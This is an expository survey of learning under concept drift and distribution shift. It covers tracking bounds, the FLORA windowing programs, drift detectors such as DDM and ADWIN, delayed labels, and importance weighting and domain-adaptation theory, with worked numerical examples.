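A learner can do better if every label is correct and, at each step, some available rule is exactly right. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied this case with a fixed distribution of inputs, so only the concept drifts. They defined Δ as the probability that two successive concepts disagree about a random input.

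Without noise, the error due to chance falls roughly as d/m instead of √(d/m), because mistakes soon reveal a bad rule. Balancing d/m against mΔ gives a window of √(d/Δ) and an error of √(dΔ). With the same d and Δ as before, the window is about 316 examples and the error about 0.03. Helmbold and Long prove that their algorithm keeps its error below ε if Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). For some common classes of rules, they also prove that no algorithm can follow drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, however much computing it uses. One such class is half-spaces, which separate positive from negative inputs with a flat boundary.

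They explain the limit with a water truck that drives slowly along a dusty road and is either spraying or empty. Somebody repeatedly picks a random point on the road, and an observer must predict whether it is wet before looking. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first time the observer predicts a point behind the truck, they have a 50% chance of being right, but after that they know whether the truck is spraying. With n trucks on n roads, the observer has to find out about each truck separately.

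If the trucks together cover a fraction Δ of the total road at each step, then after √(n/Δ) steps they have covered a fraction √(nΔ). On many roads, however, the observer has not yet seen any point behind the truck. The chance of a mistake then is therefore about √(nΔ), up to a constant factor, whatever method the observer uses. For n = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the trucks have covered about 3% of the road.

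If the concept can change without limit, no learner can follow it. Helmbold and Long imagine an adversary that chooses at random, before every example, whether all inputs are positive or all are negative. The earlier labels give no information about the next one, so every prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong. Choosing a window therefore requires assuming some limit on the change. Helmbold and Long's algorithm does not need Δ as an input, but they point out that aiming for a particular accuracy amounts to assuming that drift is slow enough to allow it.

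The limit can apply to how often the concept changes instead of how much. *Learning Time-varying Concepts*, by Kuh, Petsche and Rivest, allows changes of any size but requires them to be infrequent enough on average. After each change, a fixed-size window contains some outdated examples until new ones replace them. If the learner needs a window of 1,000 examples and can tolerate outdated examples in it 5% of the time, the changes must be about 20,000 examples apart on average.

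In a later paper, *Incrementally Learning Time-varying Half-planes*, the three researchers studied learners that store no examples. A line through the centre of a circle separates positive from negative points, and an adversary keeps rotating it. The learner changes its own line only after a mistake. Even if each mistake revealed the exact position of the true line, the learner would still be wrong at a rate of about √(2Δ/π), where Δ is the fraction of points the true line moves past at each step. When Δ is 0.01%, the error rate is about 0.8%, or 80 times the rate of change, because the true line keeps moving between mistakes while the learner's line stays still. A simple method that turns the learner's line just far enough to correct each mistake is wrong about 1.3% of the time at the same Δ.

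The learner's mistake rate also depends on the direction of the drift. If the line turns in a random direction at each step, many of its movements cancel out, and the mistake rate falls to about 0.1%. The simulations, which ran a million steps for each setting, closely matched the theory when drift was slow. However, all the labels were correct, and a learner that moves its line after every mistake would also move it after every wrong label.

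### FLORA2: a window that changes length

Both kinds of theory left practical problems unsolved. The window algorithms fixed the window's length in advance and chose a new rule from the whole window after every example. Kuh and colleagues suggested that a learner could follow faster changes if it used contradictions between examples to decide which ones to discard. Widmer and Kubat took up that suggestion in FLORA, a family of programs described in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. They assumed the concept would stay the same for long periods but could then change by any amount.

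They attribute many such changes to a "hidden context", a variable that affects the labels but the program cannot observe. For example, one of Kubat's earlier programs learned when a computer in a cluster was overloaded and should pass work to another. It could observe how many jobs were waiting for the processor and the disk, but not the mix of work, which determined the queue length that counted as overload.

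FLORA keeps the examples in its window and summarises them with short descriptions, such as "colour = green". It sorts the descriptions into three sets, according to whether they match only positive examples, only negative examples, or both, and classifies new objects with the positive set. If "colour = green" is in the positive set and a green negative example arrives, the program moves the description to the mixed set, which it keeps but does not use for predictions. Once the negative example leaves the window, the description can return to the positive set.

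STAGGER's counts grew with training, which made a well-established condition slow to change. In FLORA, an example loses all influence when it leaves the window, so recovery depends on the length of the window, not of training.

The first FLORA program had a window of fixed length, which suited the computer cluster but coped badly with other kinds of drift. FLORA2, from 1992, adjusts the length after every example. It monitors its recent accuracy and a quantity called coverage, which is the number of positive examples that the positive descriptions match, divided by the number of attribute values in those descriptions. If "size = small and colour = red" is the only description and matches ten positive examples, coverage is 10/2 = 5. After a change, old and new examples contradict each other, and the program needs many long descriptions that each match only a few examples, so coverage falls.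 The program applies the first line of this table that fits:

| Coverage and recent accuracy | Effect on the window |
|---|---|
| Coverage below 1.2, or accuracy below 70% and falling | Cut by 20% |
| Coverage above 8 and accuracy above 70% | Shrink by one example |
| Coverage above 4 and accuracy above 70% | Keep the same length |
| Anything else | Grow by one example |

Three cuts in a row remove about half the window. The second line keeps the program from storing far more examples than a stable concept requires.

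Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA2 on the three STAGGER concepts, changing the concept after every 40 training examples. After each example they measured accuracy on 100 separate test objects, and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy fell sharply at each change but soon approached 100% again. In a typical run, the window kept growing briefly after a change, then shrank as the program discarded old examples. Widmer and Kubat judged that FLORA2 recovered about as well as STAGGER, but they relied on STAGGER's published curves and did not run the two programs together.

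They also varied the size and speed of the change. In one test, each concept joined three of six yes-or-no attributes with "or", and FLORA2 recovered faster when a change replaced one attribute than when it replaced all three. In another, a new concept took over gradually, over 50, 100 or 200 examples in which some labels followed the old concept and some the new one. During such a transition, the labels look noisy under either concept. FLORA2 usually regained high accuracy soon after the transition ended, but the window shrank less steeply when the change was slow, because it was harder to detect.

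This method depends on thresholds that Widmer and Kubat chose early and kept for all their experiments, though they considered this dependence unsatisfactory. A window based on age also discards examples that are still correct. Under covariate shift, some inputs can become rare while their labels stay the same, and the program will forget what it learned about them. Widmer and Kubat describe an alternative by Salganicoff that forgets an example only after newer examples with similar inputs have arrived.

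### FLORA3: a store of old concepts

Forgetting is wasteful when old conditions return. In Schlimmer and Granger's example, a fox that forgets would have to relearn every winter to look for white rabbits. FLORA3 saves its description of a concept when the concept seems stable. When FLORA2's rule signals drift, FLORA3 searches for a saved description that is consistent with the latest example and matches the examples in the window well.

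Before reusing the old concept, it sets the concept's counts to zero, processes the examples in the window again, and removes any description that no longer matches an example. It then replaces the current concept with the revised one if the revised one is shorter. The old descriptions therefore serve as a starting point and can change if the returning conditions are only similar to the earlier ones.

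Widmer and Kubat presented the three STAGGER concepts in the same order three times, using 360 examples in all. Once old concepts began to return, FLORA3 recovered faster than FLORA2 in almost every period. But it did worse than FLORA2 when the third concept first appeared, because it sometimes reinstated an old concept by mistake. It usually stored between four and seven concepts, although there were only three.

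### FLORA4: wrong labels and real changes

Noise caused more trouble because, in FLORA2 and FLORA3, a single negative example is enough to remove a description from the positive set, even if the description matches many positive examples. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and a correct description should match 20 positive examples in the window. The chance that all 20 are labeled correctly is about 12%. When the program removes good descriptions because of wrong labels, coverage falls, and the window rule responds as it would to drift, by discarding examples that are still useful.

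FLORA4 instead evaluates each description by its record of correct predictions. It calculates an 80% confidence interval for the description's accuracy in the current window and another for the share of positive examples seen so far. If the accuracy interval lies entirely above the other interval, FLORA4 uses the description to make positive predictions. If the two overlap, it keeps the description in reserve, and if the accuracy interval lies entirely below, it deletes the description.

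Suppose half of the first 100 examples are positive. A standard formula gives an interval of about 44% to 56% for the share of positives. A description that is right 18 times out of 20 has an interval of about 78% to 96%, which lies entirely above the first interval, so the program accepts it despite two contradictions. A description that is right twice out of two has an interval of about 55% to 100%, which overlaps the first interval, so the program waits for more evidence.

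Even on data without noise, FLORA4 reacted a little more slowly than FLORA3 at first, because it rejected an old description only after several contradictions. But it then returned to high accuracy sooner, because it could tolerate a few outdated examples in the window, while a single one could prevent FLORA3 from accepting a good new description.

Widmer and Kubat then added random labels to the stream of changing concepts, a combination that Schlimmer and Granger had not tested. They replaced 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels with random ones, which made about 5%, 10% or 20% of all labels wrong. Under Angluin and Laird's factor, 40 examples with 20% wrong labels are worth about 14 clean ones.

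With 10% wrong labels, FLORA4 again reacted slightly later than FLORA3 but soon overtook it, by a clearly larger margin than without noise. Its accuracy rose quickly to about 90%, which is the highest any rule could score if the test labels were equally noisy. However, Widmer and Kubat describe only the training labels as noisy, and clean test labels would leave room for improvement. FLORA3's window grew and shrank in the middle of the third concept, when nothing was changing. With 20% wrong labels, FLORA4 still recovered after every change, although it learned the third concept slowly.

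Unlike STAGGER, FLORA4 did not do noticeably better when the errors affected only one class. Widmer and Kubat suggested that STAGGER might still be more robust than FLORA4 when noise is very heavy but one-sided.

These experiments show that a program can handle noise and drift together when the changes are large and the noise is moderate. Small changes are much harder to detect. If 10% of labels are wrong and a change makes the old rule wrong about 5% of objects, the rule's disagreements with the labels rise from 10% to 14%. Over 40 examples, the expected number of disagreements rises from 4 to 5.6, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 2. Accuracy would also stay far above FLORA's 70% threshold. Over 400 examples, the expected number rises from 40 to 56, and chance moves it by only 6 or 7, so a statistical test on the error rate could usually detect the change. Many later drift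 detectors are based on such tests.

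## Detecting change in data streams, 2000 to 2026

Factories had used tests of this kind for decades. An inspector who measures a few parts every hour expects some variation, and stops the machine only when the measurements move further from their usual level than chance would explain. In 1954 the statistician Ewan Page published a version that runs continuously. Machine learning researchers needed such tests once they turned to data streams, such as card payments and sensor readings. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) point out in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* that a program cannot store an endless stream, so it has to process each example on arrival or keep a summary. A running error rate is a very small summary, and it helps to separate noise from change because steady noise keeps it constant, while concept drift usually makes it rise.

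### An alarm at three standard deviations

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, turned this into the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which works with any learner. Let p be the share of wrong predictions among the i predictions since the current model started. If errors are independent and the true error rate is fixed, p has a standard deviation of

s = √(p(1 − p)/i).

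While the world stays the same, a learner's error should fall or level off as examples accumulate. DDM therefore stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, written p_min and s_min, and compares the current values with them after every example:

warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

At the warning, the program starts saving examples. At the alarm, it discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples saved since the warning. If the error falls again before reaching the alarm level, the program treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

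Suppose the best level was an error rate of 10% over 1,000 examples. Then s_min is about 0.0095, the warning level is about 0.119 and the alarm level is about 0.128. If the concept changes so that the model is wrong half the time, p + s typically reaches the warning level after about 24 more examples and the alarm level after about 49. The new model starts with about 25 examples, but nearly all of them follow the new concept.

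Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the error rises from 10% to 14%, the alarm comes after about 1,150 examples, partly because p still includes the 1,000 predictions from before the change. A long stable period also delays the alarm. After 10,000 stable examples instead of 1,000, the jump to 50% takes about 150 examples to detect instead of 49. This effect was worse in STAGGER, whose delay grew in proportion to the amount of earlier training, while DDM's grows roughly with the square root of that amount.

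Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three learners on eight artificial streams, with 1,000 examples of each concept. On a version of the STAGGER concepts, DDM cut a decision tree's final error from 26.5% to 1.6%. In another stream, the two classes overlapped, so no rule could always be right, and each change swapped the labels. The tree's error fell from 38.0% to 14.4%, which shows that DDM could find a large change among noisy examples. DDM did not help a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on this stream. The perceptron's error stayed at about 38%, probably because no straight boundary separates the classes well.

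Gama and colleagues also tested DDM on 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, where the task was to predict whether the price was above or below its recent average. On the last day of data, a decision tree trained on all the earlier records was wrong 18.7% of the time, and one trained on only the last year was wrong 12.5% of the time. DDM chose a training set that gave an error rate of 10.4%. They then tried 134 starting points for the training data and used the test labels to pick the best, which also gave 10.4%. DDM therefore chose useful training data, but nobody knows when the market changed, so we can't tell whether its alarms were correct.

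DDM raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time, which is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Gama and colleagues give the alarm a confidence level of 99%, but that figure applies to a single comparison, and DDM makes a new one after every example. Over a long stream, p + s is therefore more likely to cross the alarm threshold by chance at some point.

### ADWIN and its guarantee

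Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, aimed to bound the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values, such as a 1 for every wrong prediction and a 0 for every right one. After each new value, it considers every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold for any cut, it drops the oldest values and checks again. Otherwise the window keeps growing. FLORA also adjusted its window, but used thresholds its designers picked by hand.

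For parts with n₀ and n₁ values, in a window of n values, the basic version of ADWIN uses the threshold

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The user chooses δ, the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 values in each part, ε is about 0.12, so an error rate of 10% has to rise to about 22% before ADWIN detects a change at this cut. Larger parts have lower thresholds, so ADWIN can detect a big change quickly and a small one after a longer wait. A faster version, ADWIN2, stores summaries of blocks of values and checks only the cuts between blocks.

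If the true average is constant throughout the window, the chance that ADWIN shortens the window at any given step is at most δ. If the true averages of two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN removes the older part with a probability of at least 1 − δ. These guarantees do not cover smaller nonzero differences. They also assume that the values are independent and apply only to their average. ADWIN can detect that a model is making more mistakes, but the increase may come from concept drift, a harder mix of inputs or annotators who have become careless.

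Other detectors track different features of the errors. The Early Drift Detection Method, for example, measures the number of examples between one error and the next, which falls from about 10 to about 7 when the error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Khan and Sadaoui recommend it over DDM for gradual changes, but note that noise makes it more prone to false alarms.

### Ensembles that adapt without an alarm

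A learner can also adapt without deciding whether the data has changed. Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, argue that change detectors often give false reports on noisy data, and that a learner can instead assume change may always be happening. Their algorithm, Learn++.NSE, trains a new classifier on each batch of labelled examples. It tests all its classifiers on the newest batch and combines their votes, giving more weight to those that have done well recently.

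The program gives a classifier with error e a voting weight of ln((1 − e)/e), before averaging over recent batches. An error of 10% gives a weight of 2.2, an error of 30% gives 0.85, and an error of 50% or more gives zero. In calculating e, the program counts mistakes less heavily on examples that the ensemble already classified correctly, so a classifier gains more weight by being right about examples the ensemble got wrong. Averaging over several batches keeps one noisy batch from distorting all the weights.

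A classifier with no weight stays in the ensemble. If old conditions return, its error on the newest batch falls and its vote counts again, so the program doesn't have to decide when to reinstate a concept, a decision that FLORA3 sometimes got wrong. In one test with four drifting classes, Elwell and Polikar supplied 300 batches of 15 to 20 examples each, added a class partway through and later removed another. They report that the ensemble followed the changes closely in this and their other tests. The drawback is that the ensemble grows with every batch, and Elwell and Polikar advise against pruning it.

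### Labels that come late or never

DDM, ADWIN when it monitors errors, and Learn++.NSE all need the true label soon after each prediction. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of card fraud, which a bank may confirm only weeks later. Suppose labels arrive 2,000 examples late in the DDM calculation above. DDM still needs about 49 labels from the new concept, but the first arrives 2,000 predictions after the change. During that delay, the model makes about 800 extra mistakes because its error rate is 50% instead of 10%.

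The labels may also be out of date when they arrive. *When Does Oversampling Help* (2026) measures the delay relative to the length of the drift. If one concept replaces another over 10,000 examples and labels take 2,500 examples to arrive, a label still arrives before the replacement is complete. If the delay is 20,000 examples, the concept that produced the label has been replaced by the time the label arrives.

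Some labels never arrive because the model's decisions prevent it. For example, an error rate based on approved loans omits every mistaken rejection. Prati and de Faria fill the gaps with the model's predicted probabilities. An applicant with a predicted 70% chance of repaying counts as 0.7 of a repayer until the outcome is known. The correction is only as good as these probabilities, which concept drift can make wrong. In their experiments, it recovered recall (the share of a class's members that the model finds) in some real settings, but helped only partly with precision and other measures.

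Even when labels arrive promptly, a change in class proportions (label shift) can raise a classifier's error rate and trigger a false alarm. Suppose a spam filter misses 20% of spam and wrongly blocks 2% of other email. If spam rises from 20% to 50% of all email, the filter's overall error rate rises from 5.6% to 11%, although its error rate on each kind of email is unchanged. DDM would eventually raise an alarm and discard the filter. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor the error rate within each class. Their detector raised no excess false alarms under label shift, but it needs enough examples of every class. A class that makes up 1% of the stream is absent from about 37% of windows of 100 examples.

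### What inputs can reveal

Inputs are available immediately, so a program can compare recent inputs with older ones while it waits for labels. This can expose a broken sensor or a new group of customers before accuracy can be measured. But the comparison cannot detect concept shift when P(x) stays the same, as with the news reader whose interests changed. In the experiments of *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), every label-free measure changed by exactly zero under pure concept shift. Because of this limitation, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) aims only to detect changes in P(x), whether or not the relation between inputs and labels also changes.

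Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. With a million old inputs and a million new ones, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations in an input's average is about seven standard errors, so a test will detect it even if it affects no predictions. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict which of them will leave. A monitor may detect a change in these inputs, but without labels it cannot distinguish a change in customers' behavior from a change in the mix of customers the model receives.

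Another approach monitors the model's behaviour. *STUDD* (2021) trains a second model to imitate the first one's predictions and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. This needs no new labels, but both models receive only inputs, so pure concept shift doesn't change how much they disagree.

### Fourteen detectors on real data

Researchers had long tested detectors on artificial streams, because nobody knows exactly when real data changed. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) put known changes into seven real data sets, including the electricity records. They shuffled each data set to remove any drift it already had, then introduced one change at a random point in its second half. They repeated this 50 times for each kind of change in each data set. To test a detector on one data set, they tuned its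 settings on the other six.

The experiments used four kinds of change. Dropping many examples of one class produced label shift, and giving one class the label of another produced concept shift. Dropping every example in which a chosen feature was above its median produced covariate shift. The fourth change rearranged the features, so values from one column appeared in another. Each change happened either at once or gradually over 500 to 2,500 examples. The deadline for a correct alarm was 500 to 2,500 examples after the change was complete, depending on the data set.

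The table gives F1 scores for sudden changes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (here, the share of changes detected). A perfect score is 1. SEED compares blocks of a window much as ADWIN does, and STEPD compares recent accuracy with accuracy on all earlier data. ABCD(X) monitors only inputs. It learns to compress them and measures how well it can reconstruct them.

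| Detector | Features above median dropped | Features rearranged | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| STUDD | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent, but they scored below 0.4 on everything except rearranged features. ABCD(X) detected rearranged features almost perfectly but failed on the other changes. It could not have detected the relabelling, which does not change the inputs. Its score of 0.02 for dropped examples is more surprising, because dropping them removes half the range of a feature. The remaining inputs may have been about as easy to reconstruct as before.

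False alarms account for many of the low scores. GMA caught nearly every change, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. On gradual changes, DDM's recall was between 0.69 and 0.89, but more than 90% of its alarms were false. SEED did better, but only 23% of its alarms were correct when the relabelling was gradual. Cerqueira and colleagues compare false-alarm rates and delays by rank. SEED ranked near the middle for false alarms, and ABCD, the version of ABCD(X) that monitors errors, had the fewest among the more accurate detectors. The delay figures leave out missed changes, so a detector that finds only the obvious ones can appear fast.

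The benchmark also included the STAGGER concepts, where DDM scored 0.04 on sudden changes. This is consistent with the large gains of 2004, because Gama and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final model, while Cerqueira and colleagues measured the timing of the alarms. A detector with many false alarms can still keep a model up to date by triggering frequent retraining. Missing a change that hardly affects the error rate may do no harm, although it lowers the F1 score.

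Shuffling makes the timing of a change certain, but it also removes seasons, trends and runs of similar examples. In a real stream, errors often cluster. If predictions came in groups of five that were all right or all wrong, the true standard deviation of p would be more than twice DDM's estimate, and its alarm threshold of three standard deviations would actually be about 1.3. The benchmark therefore probably understates false alarms on ordered data. It also supplied every label immediately, used one change per run and left out concepts that evolve continuously. Most of its results come from a single classifier, a decision tree for streams, although the ranking of detectors stayed much the same when Cerqueira and colleagues tried four other classifiers on the electricity data.

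Injected changes also have a known cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes in a group of patients. In one, patients become resistant to a drug. In the other, patients are more severely ill than before, so more of them receive treatment and fewer recover. Both changes can make the treatment look less effective in the records, but only resistance changes what the drug does for a given patient. An alarm based on the error rate would not distinguish them.

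## Reweighting and domain adaptation theory, 2000 to 2019

A drift detector can trigger retraining, but retraining needs new labels. From about 2000, other researchers in statistics and machine learning studied how well a learner can perform without them. The learner has labelled data from a source domain but only unlabelled inputs from the target domain, where it will be used. For example, a hospital might have diagnoses for its own patients but only undiagnosed records from a new clinic. Researchers call the task of fitting a model to the target domain "domain adaptation". It usually involves one training set and one target domain, with no further changes in the data.

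### Weighting the examples

Under covariate shift, the target distribution is Q(x) P(y | x), because only the inputs change in frequency. The expected error in the target domain is therefore a sum over all pairs (x, y), each with weight Q(x) P(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

R_Q(f) = Σ [Q(x) / P(x)] · P(x) P(y | x) · (1 if f is wrong on (x, y), otherwise 0).

This is an average over the source domain, with each example weighted by Q(x)/P(x). This ratio, called the importance weight, depends only on inputs, so estimating it requires no target labels.

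Suppose that a diagnostic model makes more mistakes on old patients, and that it moves from a mostly young population to a mostly old one:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% |
| Share in deployment | 30% | 70% |
| Error rate | 2% | 20% |
| Importance weight | 1/3 | 7 |

The expected error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% on the training distribution, but 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6% in deployment. In 1,000 held-out examples from the source domain, the developer would find about 18 errors on young patients and 20 on old ones. Weighting each of the 18 by 1/3 and each of the 20 by 7 gives 6 + 140 = 146 errors per 1,000, matching the 14.6% deployment error.

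The estimate is less precise than it looks, because 140 of those 146 errors come from only 100 old patients. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49) = 200.

The 1,000 weighted examples are therefore worth about 200 examples from the target domain. If old patients made up only 1% of the training data, each of their examples would have a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would be about 20.

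### When weights improve the model

Developers can also use the weights in training, by minimising the weighted error instead of the ordinary one. Whether this helps depends on what the model can express. Suppose that a blood marker indicates disease above 10 in young patients and above 20 in old ones, and that 20% of each group have readings between 10 and 20. A model with a single threshold for everybody must get one group's readings in that range wrong:

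| Threshold | Error in training | Error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 6% |

Unweighted training selects a threshold of 10, which is worse for deployment. With weights of 1/3 and 7, the training error becomes 14% for a threshold of 10 and 6% for 20, so weighted training selects 20. A model with a separate threshold for each age group can learn both thresholds from either population, so weighting only makes its estimates noisier.

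Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift*, proved a general version of this. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true relation between inputs and labels. For a misspecified model, the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) gives the best weights when the sample is very large. For a correctly specified model, maximum likelihood with equal weights is best. When the model is misspecified and the sample is moderate, the best weights lie between these two, and Shimodaira chose them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

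In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) briefly explains the result for correct models. The true parameters give the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so they also give the highest average over any mixture of inputs. Changing the mixture therefore doesn't change which parameters are best.

The developer has to estimate the weights. The obvious method, which estimates the two input densities separately and divides one by the other, works badly when each input has many features. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) estimated the ratio directly instead. Another method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input that has a probability c of coming from the target domain has weight c/(1 − c). In the age example, c is 87.5% for an old patient, which gives the correct weight of 7. When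 c is close to 1, a small error in c changes the weight greatly. The weight is 49 when c is 98% and 99 when c is 99%.

### A group with no training examples

If the training data contain no old patients, their weight is 0.7/0, which is undefined. The developer knows only that young patients contribute 0.3 × 2% = 0.6 percentage points to the deployment error. Old patients could contribute anything from 0 to 70 points, so the total lies between 0.6% and 70.6%. Larger samples of young patients do not narrow this range.

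The same problem can arise less visibly when inputs have many features. Johansson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that such inputs often contain details that are unrelated to the label but distinguish the two domains. For example, scans from two hospitals might show the same diseases but carry different marks from the scanners, so no target image has an exact counterpart in the training data. The developer can ignore the marks only by assuming that they are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

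### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input. An example with label y has weight Q(y)/P(y), but Q(y), the frequency of that class in the target domain, is unknown. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimated these frequencies from a classifier's predictions. In their example, a pneumonia detector was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients, and its users want to know how many actually have it.

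Label shift leaves the typical inputs of each class unchanged, so the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before. These rates form its confusion matrix, which the developer can measure on held-out source data. In the screening test described earlier, 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people test positive. If a share π of the clinic's population is ill and 14% of results are positive, then

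0.14 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π),

so π = 0.04/0.8 = 5%. With k classes, the same reasoning gives k equations, which the developer solves by inverting the confusion matrix. The resulting weights for retraining are 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for ill people and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for healthy ones. After submitting their paper, Lipton and his co-authors learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966, also for screening tests.

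The classifier can be inaccurate or biased as long as its predictions distinguish the classes at all, but a poor one gives a noisy estimate. Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 people and knows the confusion matrix exactly. The estimate of 5% then has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the test had 60% sensitivity and specificity instead of 90%, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the estimated share of ill people could easily be negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. They also recommend equal numbers of each class in the training data where possible, because this keeps the weights moderate.

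Their method assumes that label shift holds, that every class in the target domain occurs in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. They tested it on images of handwritten digits and on small photographs, where it estimated the class frequencies well and improved the classifiers. But they created the shift by resampling images from each class, so label shift held by construction.

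The formula returns an answer even if label shift doesn't hold. In the covariate-shift version of the screening example, it still gives 5%, although about 21% of the clinic's population are ill. Lipton and colleagues propose a partial check, in which the developer reweights the source data with the estimated class frequencies and compares the reweighted inputs with the target inputs. A large mismatch means that label shift is false. But the check cannot detect a failure of label shift when the only input is a positive or negative result, because the method sets π to make the reweighted results match the target results.

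### A bound on the target error

Both kinds of weighting assume an exact relation between the domains. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what a learner can guarantee when the relation is only approximate. Let H be the set of rules that the learner can choose from. For every rule h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ,

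with a further term for sampling error when the learner estimates d from data.

The divergence d measures how much the source and target domains differ, using only the rules in H. Any two rules disagree at some rate in each domain. The largest difference between the source and target rates, over all pairs of rules in H, is d/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Differences between the domains that don't change how often any two rules disagree therefore don't count, as in the analysis of drift by Mohri and Muñoz Medina.

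The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single rule in H can achieve. If no rule does well in both domains, good performance in the source domain is a poor predictor of performance in the target domain.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement there.
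2. The rate of disagreement in the target domain exceeds the rate in the source domain by at most d/2.
3. In the source domain, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, d/2 and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

In the single-threshold model, suppose that marker readings have the same distribution in young and old patients. Then d is zero for rules that use only the reading, because their inputs are distributed identically in both domains. The threshold of 10 has the lowest joint error, so λ is 2% + 14% = 16%. For that threshold, the bound is 2% + 0 + 16% = 18%, and the actual target error is 14%. The bound exceeds the source error only because of λ, which comparing unlabelled readings would not reveal.

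Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a version of d by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than guessing, classifiers of that kind can't separate the domains well. Finding the best such classifier is usually too hard, so the practical estimate tends to be lower than the true value, and a bound computed from it may not hold.

One test of the theory used Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. A linear classifier learned to recognise positive reviews of one kind of product and then classified reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing alone was above 0.5, so the bound could not guarantee better accuracy than chance. The bound was more useful for comparing sources, since more distant sources did lead to higher errors.

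The theory also covers how much weight a learner should give to a few target labels. Extra weight on a small group reduces precision, and the formula for this loss gives a factor of 5 in the age example, the same as the fall from 1,000 examples to 200. With values close to those of the review experiment, once the learner has about 3,130 target labels, the bound is lowest when it ignores the source data entirely, because even an unlimited supply of book reviews would add more bias than information.

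### Impossibility results

In the same year, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions:

- The unlabelled distributions of the two domains are similar.
- Some available rule has a low error in both domains.
- The relation of label to input is the same in both domains, as under covariate shift.

They proved that without either of the first two, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee successful learning by any method that lacks target labels.

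The lender who starts to accept self-employed applicants lacks the first assumption, and can fail even if the other two hold.

The second assumption is needed because similarity depends on what the rules can distinguish. Suppose all marker readings are whole numbers, even in the source domain and odd in the target domain. If the numbers are finely spaced, the two domains look almost the same to any single-threshold rule. Covariate shift also holds, because no reading occurs in both domains, so no reading's label can differ between them. Yet every odd reading could have the opposite label to its even neighbours, and then any threshold that did well in the source domain would fail in the target.

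Reweighting can also make results worse. Ben-David, Lu and their co-authors constructed pairs of tasks that give the learner exactly the same data, but where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. Suppose, for example, that the old patients in training are about 60 and the target patients are about 80. A method that gives extra weight to the nearest matches will favour the 60-year-olds and choose a threshold of 20. This is right if 80-year-olds resemble 60-year-olds. But if the correct threshold for 80-year-olds is 10, as it is for young patients, the reweighted model misclassifies 20% of them, while ordinary training would have classified them all correctly.

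Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these can be unlabelled target examples, which are often easy to obtain, and the number of labelled examples needed depends only on the complexity of the rules, as in ordinary learning.

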